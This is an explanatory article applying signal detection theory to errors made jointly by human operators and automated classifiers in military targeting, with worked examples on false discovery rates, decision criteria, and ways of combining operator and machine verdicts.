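# Signal detection models of joint operator and classifier error in targeting

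## The two errors and how signal detection theory measures them

Signal detection models of joint targeting error describe mathematically how often a human operator and an automated classifier, working as a pair, mistake something else for a target or miss a target that is there. The models treat each as an imperfect detector that examines an object, obtains noisy evidence about what it is, and classifies it as a target or a non-target. They compute the pair's accuracy from each detector's accuracy, its readiness to call things targets, and how often the two make the same mistakes.

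Engineers devised signal detection theory to describe how well electronic receivers pick radio signals out of noise, and in the 1950s psychologists extended it to people trying to detect faint stimuli, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock recount in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000). They also note that the same measures apply to a person, a machine, or the two together, which is why the theory suits the study of joint operator and classifier error. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, lists baggage screening and the reading of medical images among the theory's applications.

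### The task

A well-documented current example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the sequence. Computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts review and validate the machine's labels. In the same interface, a user can then select a detection, compare the available strike assets and order the strike. The United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir, the company behind the software, and reports that the operator's only act can be to approve a target, after which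 the system connects sensor to weapon.

The value of that approval is hard to judge from outside. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays journalist Katrina Manson's account of an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each object. This second-hand account of one man's habit doesn't provide an error rate, but it points to an extreme case in which an operator accepts everything and so removes none of the classifier's false alarms.

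In these simplified models, a classifier labels each object as target or non-target and sends the objects it labels as targets to a human operator as nominations. The operator looks at the imagery and confirms or rejects each nomination. The models count every confirmed object as struck and leave out whatever happens between the confirmation and the strike. The classifier and operator can together make two kinds of error, striking something that is not a valid target or missing something that is.

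In signal detection theory, calling a valid target a target is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Calling a non-target a target is a false alarm, and not doing so is a correct rejection. Two rates describe all four outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of valid targets that a detector calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that it calls targets. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

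### A running example, and the false discovery rate

Take 1,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. The share of valid targets among all objects is the base rate, here p = 0.10. Suppose that the classifier has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and that the operator, working without the classifier, has 0.80 and 0.20. Each of them, examining all 1,000 objects alone, would produce these results:

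| | Classifier | Unaided operator |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found (of 100) | 90 | 80 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 20 |
| Non-targets called targets (of 900) | 90 | 180 |
| Non-targets left alone | 810 | 720 |
| Share of all objects judged correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Share of "target" calls that are wrong | 50% | 69% |

The classifier classifies 90% of the objects correctly, yet half of its nominations are wrong because non-targets outnumber targets nine to one. The tenth of non-targets that it wrongly nominates therefore equals, in number of objects, the nine-tenths of targets that it correctly nominates.

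The last row of the table is the false discovery rate, the share of objects called targets that are not valid targets. Bayes' theorem gives it from the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate. Among all objects, a proportion Hp are targets called targets, and a proportion F(1 − p) are non-targets called targets. The false discovery rate is the second quantity divided by the sum of both:

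FDR = F(1 − p) / [F(1 − p) + Hp]

For the classifier this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The odds that a nominated object is a target are the odds before nomination, p/(1 − p), multiplied by H/F. Here the odds before nomination are 1 to 9 and H/F is 9, so the odds after nomination are even.

The false discovery rate depends on both the detector and how common targets are where it is used, whereas H and F, at least in the simple model, depend only on the detector. If half the objects in a set of test images are targets, only 10% of this classifier's nominations will be wrong. In an area where one object in a hundred is a target, about 92% of the same classifier's nominations will be wrong. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes this point about cars: collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning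 system with few false alarms will mostly sound when no collision is coming. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know the base rate behind it, and commanders in the field usually have to guess the base rate.

The share of correct judgements is an even worse measure. A detector that never called anything a target would be right about all 900 non-targets and wrong about all 100 targets, so it would score 90% correct, the same as the classifier. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopaedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, shows that this measure can mislead even when both classes are equally common. He compares two imaginary people in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and scores 84% correct. The other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50, and scores 74%. The second looks worse but may just be more willing to say yes, and finding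 out requires a model that separates ability from that willingness.

### Two overlapping distributions

The standard model assumes that a detector reduces everything it gathers about an object to one number, the strength of the evidence that the object is a target. This might be the output score in a classifier, and in a person it is something like a degree of conviction, which nobody else can observe. The evidence varies within each class, since a farm vehicle may look very like a missile launcher, and a launcher under netting may hardly look like one. Targets and non-targets therefore have overlapping distributions of evidence, with the evidence for targets higher on average. The equal-variance Gaussian model assumes both distributions are bell curves of the same width.

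In signal detection theory, a detector has a criterion, a threshold of evidence above which it classifies the object as a target. Because the evidence curves for targets and non-targets overlap, no criterion avoids both errors. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

Measure evidence in standard deviations and put zero at the point where the two curves cross, halfway between their peaks. If the peaks are a distance d′ ("d prime") apart, the non-targets centre on −d′/2 and the targets on +d′/2. Let c be the position of the criterion, and let Φ(x) be the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The hit rate is the part of the target curve above c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the non-target curve above c:

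H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function z undoes Φ: it turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. Applying it to both lines gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the distance between the peaks, and adding them leaves the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity is the detector's sensitivity, its ability to separate targets from non-targets wherever the threshold lies. The second is its bias, c, which is negative when the detector favors calling things targets and positive when it favors calling them non-targets. (Landy measures c from the peak of the non-target curve instead of the crossing point, which makes every value larger by d′/2.) *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case in which the peaks are two standard deviations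 apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation below the crossing point. That detector has a hit rate of 0.93 but also a false-alarm rate of 0.31.

For the classifier in the running example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.56 and c is zero. For the operator, the values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68 and c is again zero. The classifier is the more sensitive detector, and neither is biased towards yes or no. Wixted's two imaginary people have almost the same sensitivity, about 2.0 and 2.05, but they put the criterion in different places.

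The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from high to low and d′ stays fixed. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and a higher d′ brings the curve closer to the corner where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Analysts can use these curves to compare detectors that have different criteria. If the classifier's criterion were lowered until its false-alarm rate matched the operator's 0.20, its hit rate would be about 0.96, compared with the operator's 0.80. If the criterion were raised until the classifier's hit rate was 0.80, its false-alarm rate would be 0.04.

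Developers of classifiers often report the area under this curve instead of d′. Landy proves that the area equals the probability that a detector shown one target and one non-target will pick the target. The area is 0.965 for the classifier and 0.88 for the operator. Like d′, it does not depend on the base rate, so it does not show that half the nominations are wrong.

### Where the criterion should be

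Sensitivity depends on sensors, training and image quality. The criterion is a choice, and the theory has a definite answer to where it should go if the aim is to get the best result on average. Suppose that a detector has evidence x about an object. Calling the object a target is worthwhile if the probability that it is one, times what a hit gains over a miss, exceeds the probability that it is not one, times what a correct rejection gains over a false alarm. Bayes' theorem turns those probabilities into the base rate and the heights of the two curves at x. The rule that results is to call the object a target when the likelihood ratio, the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the non-target curve, exceeds

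β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where each cost is the difference in value between the wrong answer and the right one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula in this form, along with the link to the criterion: in the equal-variance model ln β = c × d′, so the best criterion lies at c = ln β*/d′. Rare targets push it up. So do expensive false alarms, while expensive misses pull it down.

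Applied to the running example, the formula shows what the classifier's setting implies. With one target to nine non-targets the first factor is 9. A criterion of zero means β = 1, which is optimal only if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the results of moving the classifier's criterion to suit other costs, with its sensitivity unchanged:

| Relative cost | β* | c | Targets nominated | Non-targets nominated | False discovery rate |
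|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Equal costs | 9 | 0.86 | 66 | 15 | 18% |
| A false alarm costs ten times a miss | 90 | 1.76 | 32 | 1 | 3% |

Whether a given row is reasonable depends on what follows the nomination. If a false alarm wastes ten seconds of an analyst's time, the first row may be too strict. If it kills a family in a car, a nine-to-one preference for avoiding misses is very hard to defend. The same classifier's false alarms can have either result, depending on whether somebody competent checks its output, so the right criterion is undefined until one knows what the operator does.

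Landy describes the usual finding that when targets become rare, or one error becomes much more serious than the other, observers move their criterion toward the optimum given by the formula, but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite the same insufficient adjustment in industrial inspection and military target detection. The optimum is therefore a benchmark for judging operators, but a poor prediction of what they will do. An aided operator's criterion may also depend on whether the classifier has nominated the object.

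### What the model takes for granted

The formula for d′ gives a number for nearly any pair of rates, whether or not the model fits. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and they consider the second condition more doubtful. If either condition fails, d′ changes when the criterion moves, so a detector can seem to gain or lose skill merely by becoming more cautious. Yes-or-no answers cannot reveal the failure, because a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate always exactly fit some pair of normal distributions with equal standard deviations. Testing the conditions requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, which supply several points on the ROC curve. If both conditions hold, those points fall on a straight line with a slope of one after the rates are converted to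 z-scores. A classifier that outputs a score can easily supply such points, but a confirm-or-reject button does not collect them from the operator.

The counts in the first row of the table above follow from the stated rates alone. Those in the other two rows are extrapolations along the model's curve, and the bottom row is the least reliable because it depends on the thin tail of the non-target distribution. If that tail were only slightly fatter than the normal curve's, one false alarm would become several.

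A deeper assumption is that every object either is or is not a valid target. Parasuraman and colleagues object that this holds in the laboratory, where the experimenter defines the signal, but often fails elsewhere. Their examples include a sonar operator watching for the line that marks an approaching submarine, which looks different depending on the submarine's speed and the currents, and air traffic controllers who treat two aircraft as a conflict at different distances in different traffic. They propose letting an object be a signal to some degree between 0 and 1. The difficulty seems at least as serious in targeting, where a truck's status can depend on who is in it and what it did an hour ago, and imagery may not be enough to determine that status. The two-class model remains usable if someone can say afterwards, by a fixed standard, which objects were valid targets; otherwise, H and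 F have no definite values to estimate.

### From one detector to two

The analysis of a person and an automated detector as a joint system began outside targeting. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which concerns conflict warnings in aircraft, credits Pollack and Madans with the first study, in 1964, and Robert Sorkin and David Woods with the first detailed analysis. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) considered flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms. An automated monitor watches a process and raises an alert. A human monitor, once alerted, may examine the data and confirm or reject the machine's decision. They modelled the two as detectors observing partially correlated noisy channels, so some of the same noise misleads both.

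Sorkin and Woods's main result is that setting the machine's criterion to give the automated monitor its best detection and false-alarm rates, as designers usually do, does not give the best performance for the human and machine together. Their joint performance is highly sensitive to how the machine's criterion interacts with the human's monitoring strategy. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make large gains by considering the operator's workload when choosing the criterion. In the running example, when misses and false alarms count equally, the classifier alone does best at the strict setting, which nominates 66 targets and 15 non-targets. But an operator who sees only nominations cannot recover the 34 targets that the classifier has discarded. At the looser setting, 90 targets reach the operator, along with 90 non-targets that the operator might remove by looking carefully.

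## When the operator and the classifier must both say yes

The rule for combining the two verdicts into one decision partly determines how many of those 90 false nominations the operator removes, and how many real targets go with them. Pollack and Madans proposed two simple rules in *On the Performance of a Combination of Detectors* (1964). Under the first, the pair calls an object a target only if both members do, while under the second, a yes from either member is enough. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call the first rule "yes/yes" and the second, under which the pair's answer is no only when both members' answers are no, "no/no".

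In practice, the first rule means sending the classifier's nominations to an operator, so a target is confirmed only if the classifier and then the operator say yes. The operator never sees what the classifier discards. In the running example, even if the operator confirmed all 90 nominated targets and rejected all 90 false nominations, the pair would still miss the 10 targets the classifier discarded.

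### Multiplying the rates

Take a valid target. The probability that the pair confirms it is the probability that the classifier nominates it, times the probability that the operator confirms a target *that the classifier has nominated*. This is true of any pair. The simple model then replaces the second probability with the operator's ordinary hit rate, measured on all targets, and does the same with the false-alarm rate for non-targets. Writing the classifier's rates with a subscript C and the operator's with O, the both-yes rule gives:

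H(team) = H_C × H_O

F(team) = F_C × F_O

Under the either-yes rule, the pair misses a target only if both members miss it, and it leaves a non-target alone only if both do:

H(team) = 1 − (1 − H_C)(1 − H_O)

F(team) = 1 − (1 − F_C)(1 − F_O)

In the example, the both-yes rule gives a hit rate of 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The either-yes rule gives 0.98 and 0.28. Over the 1,000 objects:

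| | Classifier alone | Both must say yes | Either may say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found (of 100) | 90 | 72 | 98 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 28 | 2 |
| Non-targets called targets (of 900) | 90 | 18 | 252 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 20% | 72% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |

The false discovery rate under the both-yes rule also follows from the odds. The classifier's yes multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. The operator's yes multiplies them by 0.80/0.20, or 4, to 4:1, so one in five confirmed objects is not a target. Of the 28 missed targets, 10 never reached the operator, who rejected the other 18.

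The either-yes rule finds nearly every target, but almost three quarters of the objects it labels as targets are not targets. It also requires the operator to search the 820 objects that the classifier did not nominate, whereas under the both-yes rule the operator examines only the 180 that it did. The two rules have the same d′ and opposite biases, with the both-yes rule strict and the either-yes rule lenient. The symmetry is exact here because neither the operator nor the classifier is biased alone.

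### The assumption behind the multiplication

Replacing the operator's hit rate on nominated targets with the hit rate on all targets requires conditional independence, meaning that once the object's class is given, an error by one detector does not change the probability of an error by the other. This assumption applies only within each class. Among non-targets, for instance, the operator must be equally likely to mistake an object for a target whether or not the classifier did. Across all objects, two competent detectors still agree much more often than chance, since both respond to real targets.

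Meyer and Kuchar list this among their simplifying assumptions, and *Feature fusion of detection systems via their ROC functions* (2012) describes it as the usual one when engineers combine the ROC curves of several detection systems. Without it, the four individual rates still put the number of confirmed targets between 70 and 80, because the classifier misses 10, the operator misses 20, and anywhere from 0 to 10 of those misses could overlap. But the number of confirmed non-targets could be anything from 0 to 90. The figure of 18 false confirmations, which people will care about most, therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption.

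Security screening offers a rough check on whether operator and classifier errors are independent. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the verdicts of inspectors and a contraband-detection model on 33,819 images, using an expert's second look as the standard. Of the 25,192 images that should have been cleared, the inspectors rejected 1,224 and the model 4,952. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about 241 false alarms, but they shared 479, about twice as many. The table doesn't report contraband that both missed, so the same check isn't possible for targets. If the operator in the running example were similarly prone to the classifier's mistakes, and confirmed 40% of false nominations instead of the assumed 20%, the pair would confirm 36 non-targets and the false discovery rate would be one third.

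Multiplying the operator's and the classifier's probabilities of saying yes assumes that they judge independently. The operator's behaviour can break this assumption even when the two make unrelated mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar distinguish a parallel arrangement, in which detectors judge separately and a fixed rule combines their verdicts, from a tandem one, in which the last detector has its own evidence and the previous detector's verdict. Confirmation is a tandem arrangement because the operator knows the classifier has already said yes. Multiplying the probabilities treats it as parallel, as though the operator didn't know the classifier had drawn a box around the object.

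### What rejecting nominations achieves by itself

The drop in false targets from 90 to 18 does not by itself show that the confirming operator is effective, because rejecting nominations at random would also reduce the count. Suppose an operator ignores the imagery and decides each nomination by a coin toss. On average, the operator confirms 45 targets and 45 non-targets. False confirmations fall by half, but half of the confirmed objects are still not valid targets, as before. The pair now misses 55 targets where the classifier alone missed 10, and the team's d′ drops from 2.56 to about 1.52.

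A coin flip has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 each, so a yes from it multiplies the odds that a target is valid by 1, which leaves them unchanged. Rejecting nine tenths of nominations at random would cut false confirmations by nine tenths but leave the false discovery rate at 50%. Reporting how many wrong nominations human review removed is therefore uninformative without the number of valid targets that the reviewers rejected.

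The operator in the running example does better than the coin, lowering the false discovery rate from 50% to 20%. That improvement requires separating targets from non-targets, but it does not show that an operator was needed to separate them.

### The classifier with a stricter threshold

Raising the classifier's threshold can also reduce the number of non-targets it passes, without an operator. People often overlook this option and compare the classifier plus the operator with the classifier alone at its original threshold. Requiring both to say yes adds the operator's judgment but also makes the rule stricter, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

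We can separate them by raising the classifier's threshold until, like the pair, it passes 18 of the 900 non-targets, a false-alarm rate of 0.02. Its sensitivity d′ is still 2.56, so z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 2.56 − 2.05 = 0.51, and the hit rate is a little under 0.70. At this setting the classifier alone finds about 70 targets with a false discovery rate of about 21%, while the pair finds 72 with a rate of 20%.

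Nearly all of the apparent gain, then, came from selecting more strictly. The operator's 180 judgements yielded two or three extra targets. In terms of wrongful strikes, a classifier strict enough to find only 72 targets would pass about 21 non-targets, while the pair passes 18. Preventing three or four wrongful strikes per 1,000 objects may well be worth the effort, but it is a much smaller effect than the reduction of 72 in the before-and-after count.

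This calculation assumes the equal-variance model. If the classifier's non-target scores had a fatter tail than the normal curve, raising the threshold would remove fewer false nominations for each target lost, and the operator would add more value. A developer with labelled test images and the classifier's scores can skip the model and read the hit rate at any false-alarm rate off the measured ROC curve.

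The second detector adds so little, despite a respectable d′ of 1.68, partly because of the gap in d′ between the two detectors. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an aid with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 reach a combined d′ of at most about 2.06 when the aid gives only a yes or a no, while two equal members with a d′ of 1 each reach about 1.3. Those figures are for people who adjust their threshold perfectly to the aid's verdict, which the both-yes rule does not require.

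### Where the classifier's threshold starts

The operator's contribution also depends on how strict the classifier is. The next table keeps the operator at 0.80 and 0.20 and varies the classifier's threshold. The fourth column gives the number of targets the classifier would find alone if its threshold were set to pass as many non-targets as the pair does.

| Nominated: targets / non-targets | Confirmed by the pair: targets / non-targets | Team d′ | Targets found by the classifier alone with as many false alarms as the pair |
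|---|---|---|---|
| 96 / 180 | 77 / 36 | 2.48 | 79 |
| 90 / 90 | 72 / 18 | 2.64 | about 70 |
| 82 / 45 | 66 / 9 | 2.73 | 59 |

The pair does worse than the classifier could do alone when the classifier is loose, and clearly better when it is strict. This operator always removes four fifths of the false nominations and loses a fifth of the targets. Raising the classifier's threshold can remove the same share of false nominations, but the share of targets lost depends on where the threshold starts. Raising a low threshold removes many non-targets and few targets, so it loses fewer targets than the operator would. Once the threshold is already high, each further increase loses many targets, and using the operator instead loses fewer. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, attribute a related result to Sorkin and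 Woods, that the combination may beat the human alone only when the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly low. They compare the combination with the human, while the table compares it with the classifier, but a stricter machine helps in both comparisons.

In the table, the team's sensitivity (d′) rises from 2.48 to 2.73 although neither member has become better at telling targets from non-targets. This happens because the product of two hit rates and the product of two false-alarm rates do not follow the ROC curve of a single equal-variance detector. The team's d′ is calculated from only one pair of rates, so its value at one threshold setting is a poor guide to its value at another.

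The strictest classifier is not necessarily the best one to pair with an operator. Sorkin and Woods's main result is that the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair, and the same is true in this example. When misses and false alarms count equally, the classifier working alone does best by nominating 66 targets and 15 non-targets, for 48 or 49 errors in all. Adding the operator at that setting leaves about 53 targets and 3 non-targets, which slightly raises the total to about 50 errors. If the classifier is loosened to nominate 82 targets and 45 non-targets, the pair makes only about 43 errors.

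If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, requiring the operator's confirmation makes the overall result worse. The classifier's original setting is already the right one for that weighting. With a false alarm weighted 1 and a miss weighted 9, the classifier's errors total 90 + 90 = 180. The pair's errors total 18 + 252 = 270, because the operator prevents 72 false alarms but adds 18 misses. An operator who knew these weights, and that every object had already passed one test, would confirm more readily. The both-yes calculation omits that adjustment because it uses the operator's rates from working alone.

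### Tests with people

Pollack and Madans compared the two rules' predictions with the performance of people working with an automated aid. Bartlett and McCarley report in one sentence, without figures, that the aided participants' sensitivity was lower than either rule predicted. Both rules discard information by reducing each member's evidence to a yes or a no, so the participants fell short of a low standard.

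Bartlett and McCarley found the same in three experiments. Participants judged whether a speckled image was mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that gave the correct answer 93% of the time. For each participant, the researchers put the person's unaided rates and the aid's rates into the either-yes formula, then compared the predicted d′ with the d′ the person achieved with the aid. The formula overestimated d′ in all three experiments, by 0.52, 0.45 and 0.40. The aid still raised participants' d′ by about half a point over their unaided performance.

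The aid's evidence was a random number drawn from one distribution for blue images and another for orange, regardless of how hard each image was to judge. Conditional independence therefore held by design, so shared difficulty can't explain the shortfall. It must come from what people did once they knew the aid's classification.

These participants could agree or disagree with the aid on every image, so they did not have to follow either rule. In a targeting system that shows the operator only nominations, the software enforces the both-yes rule, and the prediction can fail only if the operator's hit and false-alarm rates on nominated objects differ from the unaided ones. It is uncertain whether they would differ by as much as in the laboratory. But in the running example, the rule's predicted advantage over the classifier alone is less than 0.1 in d′, and a shortfall a quarter the size of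 those Bartlett and McCarley measured would erase it.

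## How an operator's threshold should shift after a machine nomination

An operator should be readier to call an ambiguous shape a target after the classifier has nominated it. In the running example, one object in ten is a target, but one nomination in two is. The both-yes calculation does not account for this difference, because it gives the operator the same hit and false-alarm rates on nominated objects as on objects in general. Robinson and Sorkin worked out how much the operator should adjust in *A Contingent Criterion Model of Computer Assisted Detection* (1985). Their model gives the operator two criteria, a lenient one for objects the classifier has nominated and a strict one for objects it has not. According to Bartlett and McCarley, this has become the usual account of how people work with an aid that gives yes-or-no answers.

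### From the verdict to the criterion

In the running example, a nomination multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 9. When the classifier passes over an object, the odds are multiplied by (1 − H_C)/(1 − F_C), which here is one ninth.

The rule for the best criterion then applies as before, with the new probability of a target in place of the base rate. When the two errors cost the same, the threshold after a nomination is, in the notation of *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement from the American Psychological Association, slightly adapted:

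β₊ = [1 − P(target | nomination)] / P(target | nomination)

c₊ = ln β₊ / d′_O

where d′_O is the operator's own sensitivity. The threshold after a pass-over, β₋, has the same form with P(target | no nomination). If the errors have different costs, both thresholds are multiplied by the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

The numerator of β₊ is the classifier's false discovery rate. An operator who knows what share of nominations are wrong, and how harmful each type of error is, can therefore set the criterion without separately knowing the classifier's hit rate, its false-alarm rate or the base rate. A running tally of past nominations would provide that share, provided that someone later establishes which ones were valid and that the next area resembles the last.

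The two criteria give the operator two pairs of rates. After a nomination they are

H₊ = Φ(d′_O/2 − c₊)

F₊ = Φ(−d′_O/2 − c₊)

and after a pass-over H₋ and F₋ follow in the same way from c₋. The team's rates are mixtures of these, weighted by how often the classifier is right and wrong:

H(team) = H_C × H₊ + (1 − H_C) × H₋

F(team) = F_C × F₊ + (1 − F_C) × F₋

The first line covers valid targets. The classifier nominates a share H_C of them, which the operator judges leniently, and the operator can still identify some of the rest under the strict criterion. The second line does the same for non-targets. In a system that shows the operator only nominations, H₋ and F₋ are zero, so the second term in each line disappears. If the operator also judges nominations at the unaided rates, the remaining terms give the both-yes rule.

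Meyer and Kuchar, crediting a 1977 paper by Murrell, point out that the ideal gap between the two criteria, measured in ln β, depends only on the classifier. In the running example, the gap is ln 9 + ln 9, or 4.39. Rarer targets or more serious false alarms raise both criteria by the same amount. Converting the gap to c means dividing by the operator's sensitivity, d′, so a less sensitive operator should shift further in response to the classifier's verdict. The operator in this example, with a d′ of 1.68, should keep the two criteria 2.61 standard deviations apart, while an operator with a d′ of 1 should keep them 4.39 apart.

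The criterion need not move equally far in both directions. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the aid and the person each have a d′ of 1, targets and non-targets are equally common, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and the aid's threshold is fairly lenient. The person's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert, and 0.31 when the aid stays silent. Silence moves the cutoff further because a lenient aid alerts so often that its silence is stronger evidence than an alert. A warning printed on every product is an extreme case, which *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model* (Lehto and Papastavrou, 1991) compares with warnings given selectively. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so H/F is 1 and the reader has no reason to move the criterion.

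### The same pair at three base rates

The next table gives the best criteria and the results for an operator who can see every object, knows the classifier's verdict on each and weighs the two errors equally. The classifier is at its original setting, and the base rates are that of the running example, a lower one and a higher one.

| Base rate | Odds that a nomination is valid | Best c after a nomination | Share of nominations to confirm | Best c after a pass-over | Team hit rate | Team false-alarm rate | Team d′ |
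|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 11 | 1.42 | 3% | 4.04 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 2.37 |
| 10% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 2.64 |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | −1.31 | 95% | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.78 |

When 10% of objects are targets, a nomination brings the odds to exactly even, so the best criterion for a nominated object is neutral, the same one the unbiased operator in the running example uses alone. For a passed-over object the odds are 1 to 81. Only about 4% of real targets look convincing enough to overcome those odds, so the operator would recover less than one of the ten that the classifier missed. The optimum is therefore almost the both-yes rule, with 72 targets and 18 non-targets confirmed. They nearly match only because the classifier's likelihood ratio of 9 cancels the prior odds of 1 to 9, which is a coincidence.

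When half the objects are targets, nine in ten of the same classifier's nominations are valid. The operator should therefore reject only the most obviously wrong nominations, and should overrule the classifier on objects it passed over when the evidence is fairly strong. Out of 500 targets and 500 non-targets, the pair then misses 41 targets and wrongly confirms 41 non-targets, for a total of 82 errors, compared with 100 for the classifier alone. If the operator kept the neutral criterion and looked only at nominations, the pair would make 150 errors.

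Half of the improvement from 100 errors to 82 comes from objects the classifier did not nominate. With nominations only, the operator makes at least about 91 errors. A screen that shows only the yellow boxes therefore adds almost no errors where targets are scarce but a good many where they are common.

As the fourth column of the table shows, a high rate of agreement with the machine is neither good nor bad evidence about an operator until one knows how often the machine's nominations are right. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" would be close to the optimum if nine in ten nominations were valid and both kinds of error were equally bad. At even odds he should have rejected half of them, and at a base rate of 1% nearly all. At that base rate, the operator and machine together make about 9 errors per 1,000 objects, compared with 10 for someone who never called anything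 a target.

### What the criterion does by itself

In experiments, operators usually shift their criterion in the right direction but by less than the model's optimum. In the next table, the base rate is still 10% and the operator sees only nominations, as in a confirm-or-reject system. The operator's sensitivity is 1.68 in every row, and only the willingness to confirm changes.

| Operator's c on nominations | Targets confirmed (of 90 nominated) | Non-targets confirmed (of 90 nominated) | False discovery rate | Total errors | Team d′ |
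|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 3 | 7% | 64 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 46 | 2.64 |
| −1 | 87 | 51 | 37% | 64 | 2.72 |
| −2 | 90 | 79 | 47% | 89 | 2.63 |

An operator whose threshold is shifted one standard deviation towards agreeing with the machine confirms 15 more targets and 33 more non-targets than the neutral operator. The false discovery rate rises from 20% to 37%, although eyesight, training and imagery are unchanged. With a shift of two standard deviations, the operator and classifier together perform almost the same as the classifier alone. A test that measures only how well operators tell targets from non-targets would give the operators in all four rows the same score.

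Team d′ is a misleading summary because the setting with the highest d′ need not be the one with the fewest errors. In the last column, team d′ is highest for the operator at −1, who makes 64 errors to the neutral operator's 46. It changes with the operator's criterion, as it did with the classifier's threshold. The contingent criterion model minimises the expected cost of errors and gives d′ as a by-product. A reported team d′ is hard to interpret without the base rate and the two criteria that produced it.

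A criterion of −1 is right if a miss is between five and six times as bad as a false alarm. With a miss weighted 9 and a false alarm 1, whether adding the operator helps or harms depends entirely on the operator's criterion. Under the both-yes rule, requiring confirmation from an operator with unaided rates raised the weighted total from the classifier's 180 to 270. At the right criterion for those weights, −1.31, the operator confirms 89 targets and 61 non-targets, and the total falls to 164. If the operator may also pick out targets that the classifier passed over, the total falls to 148. The team's hit and false-alarm rates are then 0.92 and 0.08, the same as in the 50% case, because the ninefold weight on misses offsets odds of one to nine.

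### Choosing the two thresholds together

So far the classifier's threshold has been fixed, but engineers who study sensor networks have analysed how to choose both thresholds together. In *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, Papastavrou and Athans compare the parallel arrangement, in which a fixed rule combines two separate verdicts, with the tandem arrangement, in which the second detector knows the first one's verdict.

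The tandem arrangement is provably at least as good as the parallel one, whatever the detectors, the base rate and the weights given to different errors. The second detector in a tandem can always make its own yes-or-no decision and then apply the rule that the parallel arrangement would have used. It can therefore match the parallel pair, and if its evidence is graded, it may do better by using gradations that a yes-or-no decision would discard. This result assumes an ideal second detector. A person who learns the machine's verdict before judging has more information than one who judges without it, but may misuse it.

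The operator's best thresholds in a tandem are the β₊ and β₋ above. The classifier's best threshold has a form of its own. If β* is the threshold for a detector working alone, the classifier should nominate an object when its likelihood ratio exceeds

β_C = β* × (F₊ − F₋) / (H₊ − H₋)

The fraction appears because a nomination matters only through its effect on the operator's decision. Nominating a non-target raises the chance of a false confirmation from F₋ to F₊, and nominating a target raises the chance of a correct one from H₋ to H₊. If the operator copied the classifier, the fraction would be 1 and the classifier should use the same threshold it would use alone. The better the operator is at stopping false nominations while letting real ones through, the smaller the fraction and the more freely the classifier should nominate.

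But H₊ and F₊ depend on the operator's criterion, which depends on how trustworthy nominations are, which depends on the classifier's threshold. Neither can be settled first. One way to solve the equations is to adjust each side in turn. In the running example, with equal costs and an operator who sees only nominations, the steps go like this:

- The classifier at its original setting and the neutral operator make 46 errors per 1,000 objects. The operator's F₊/H₊ is 0.20/0.80, or one quarter, so the classifier's threshold should be a quarter of its solo value of 9. It then nominates 83 targets and 50 non-targets, and the pair makes 43 errors.
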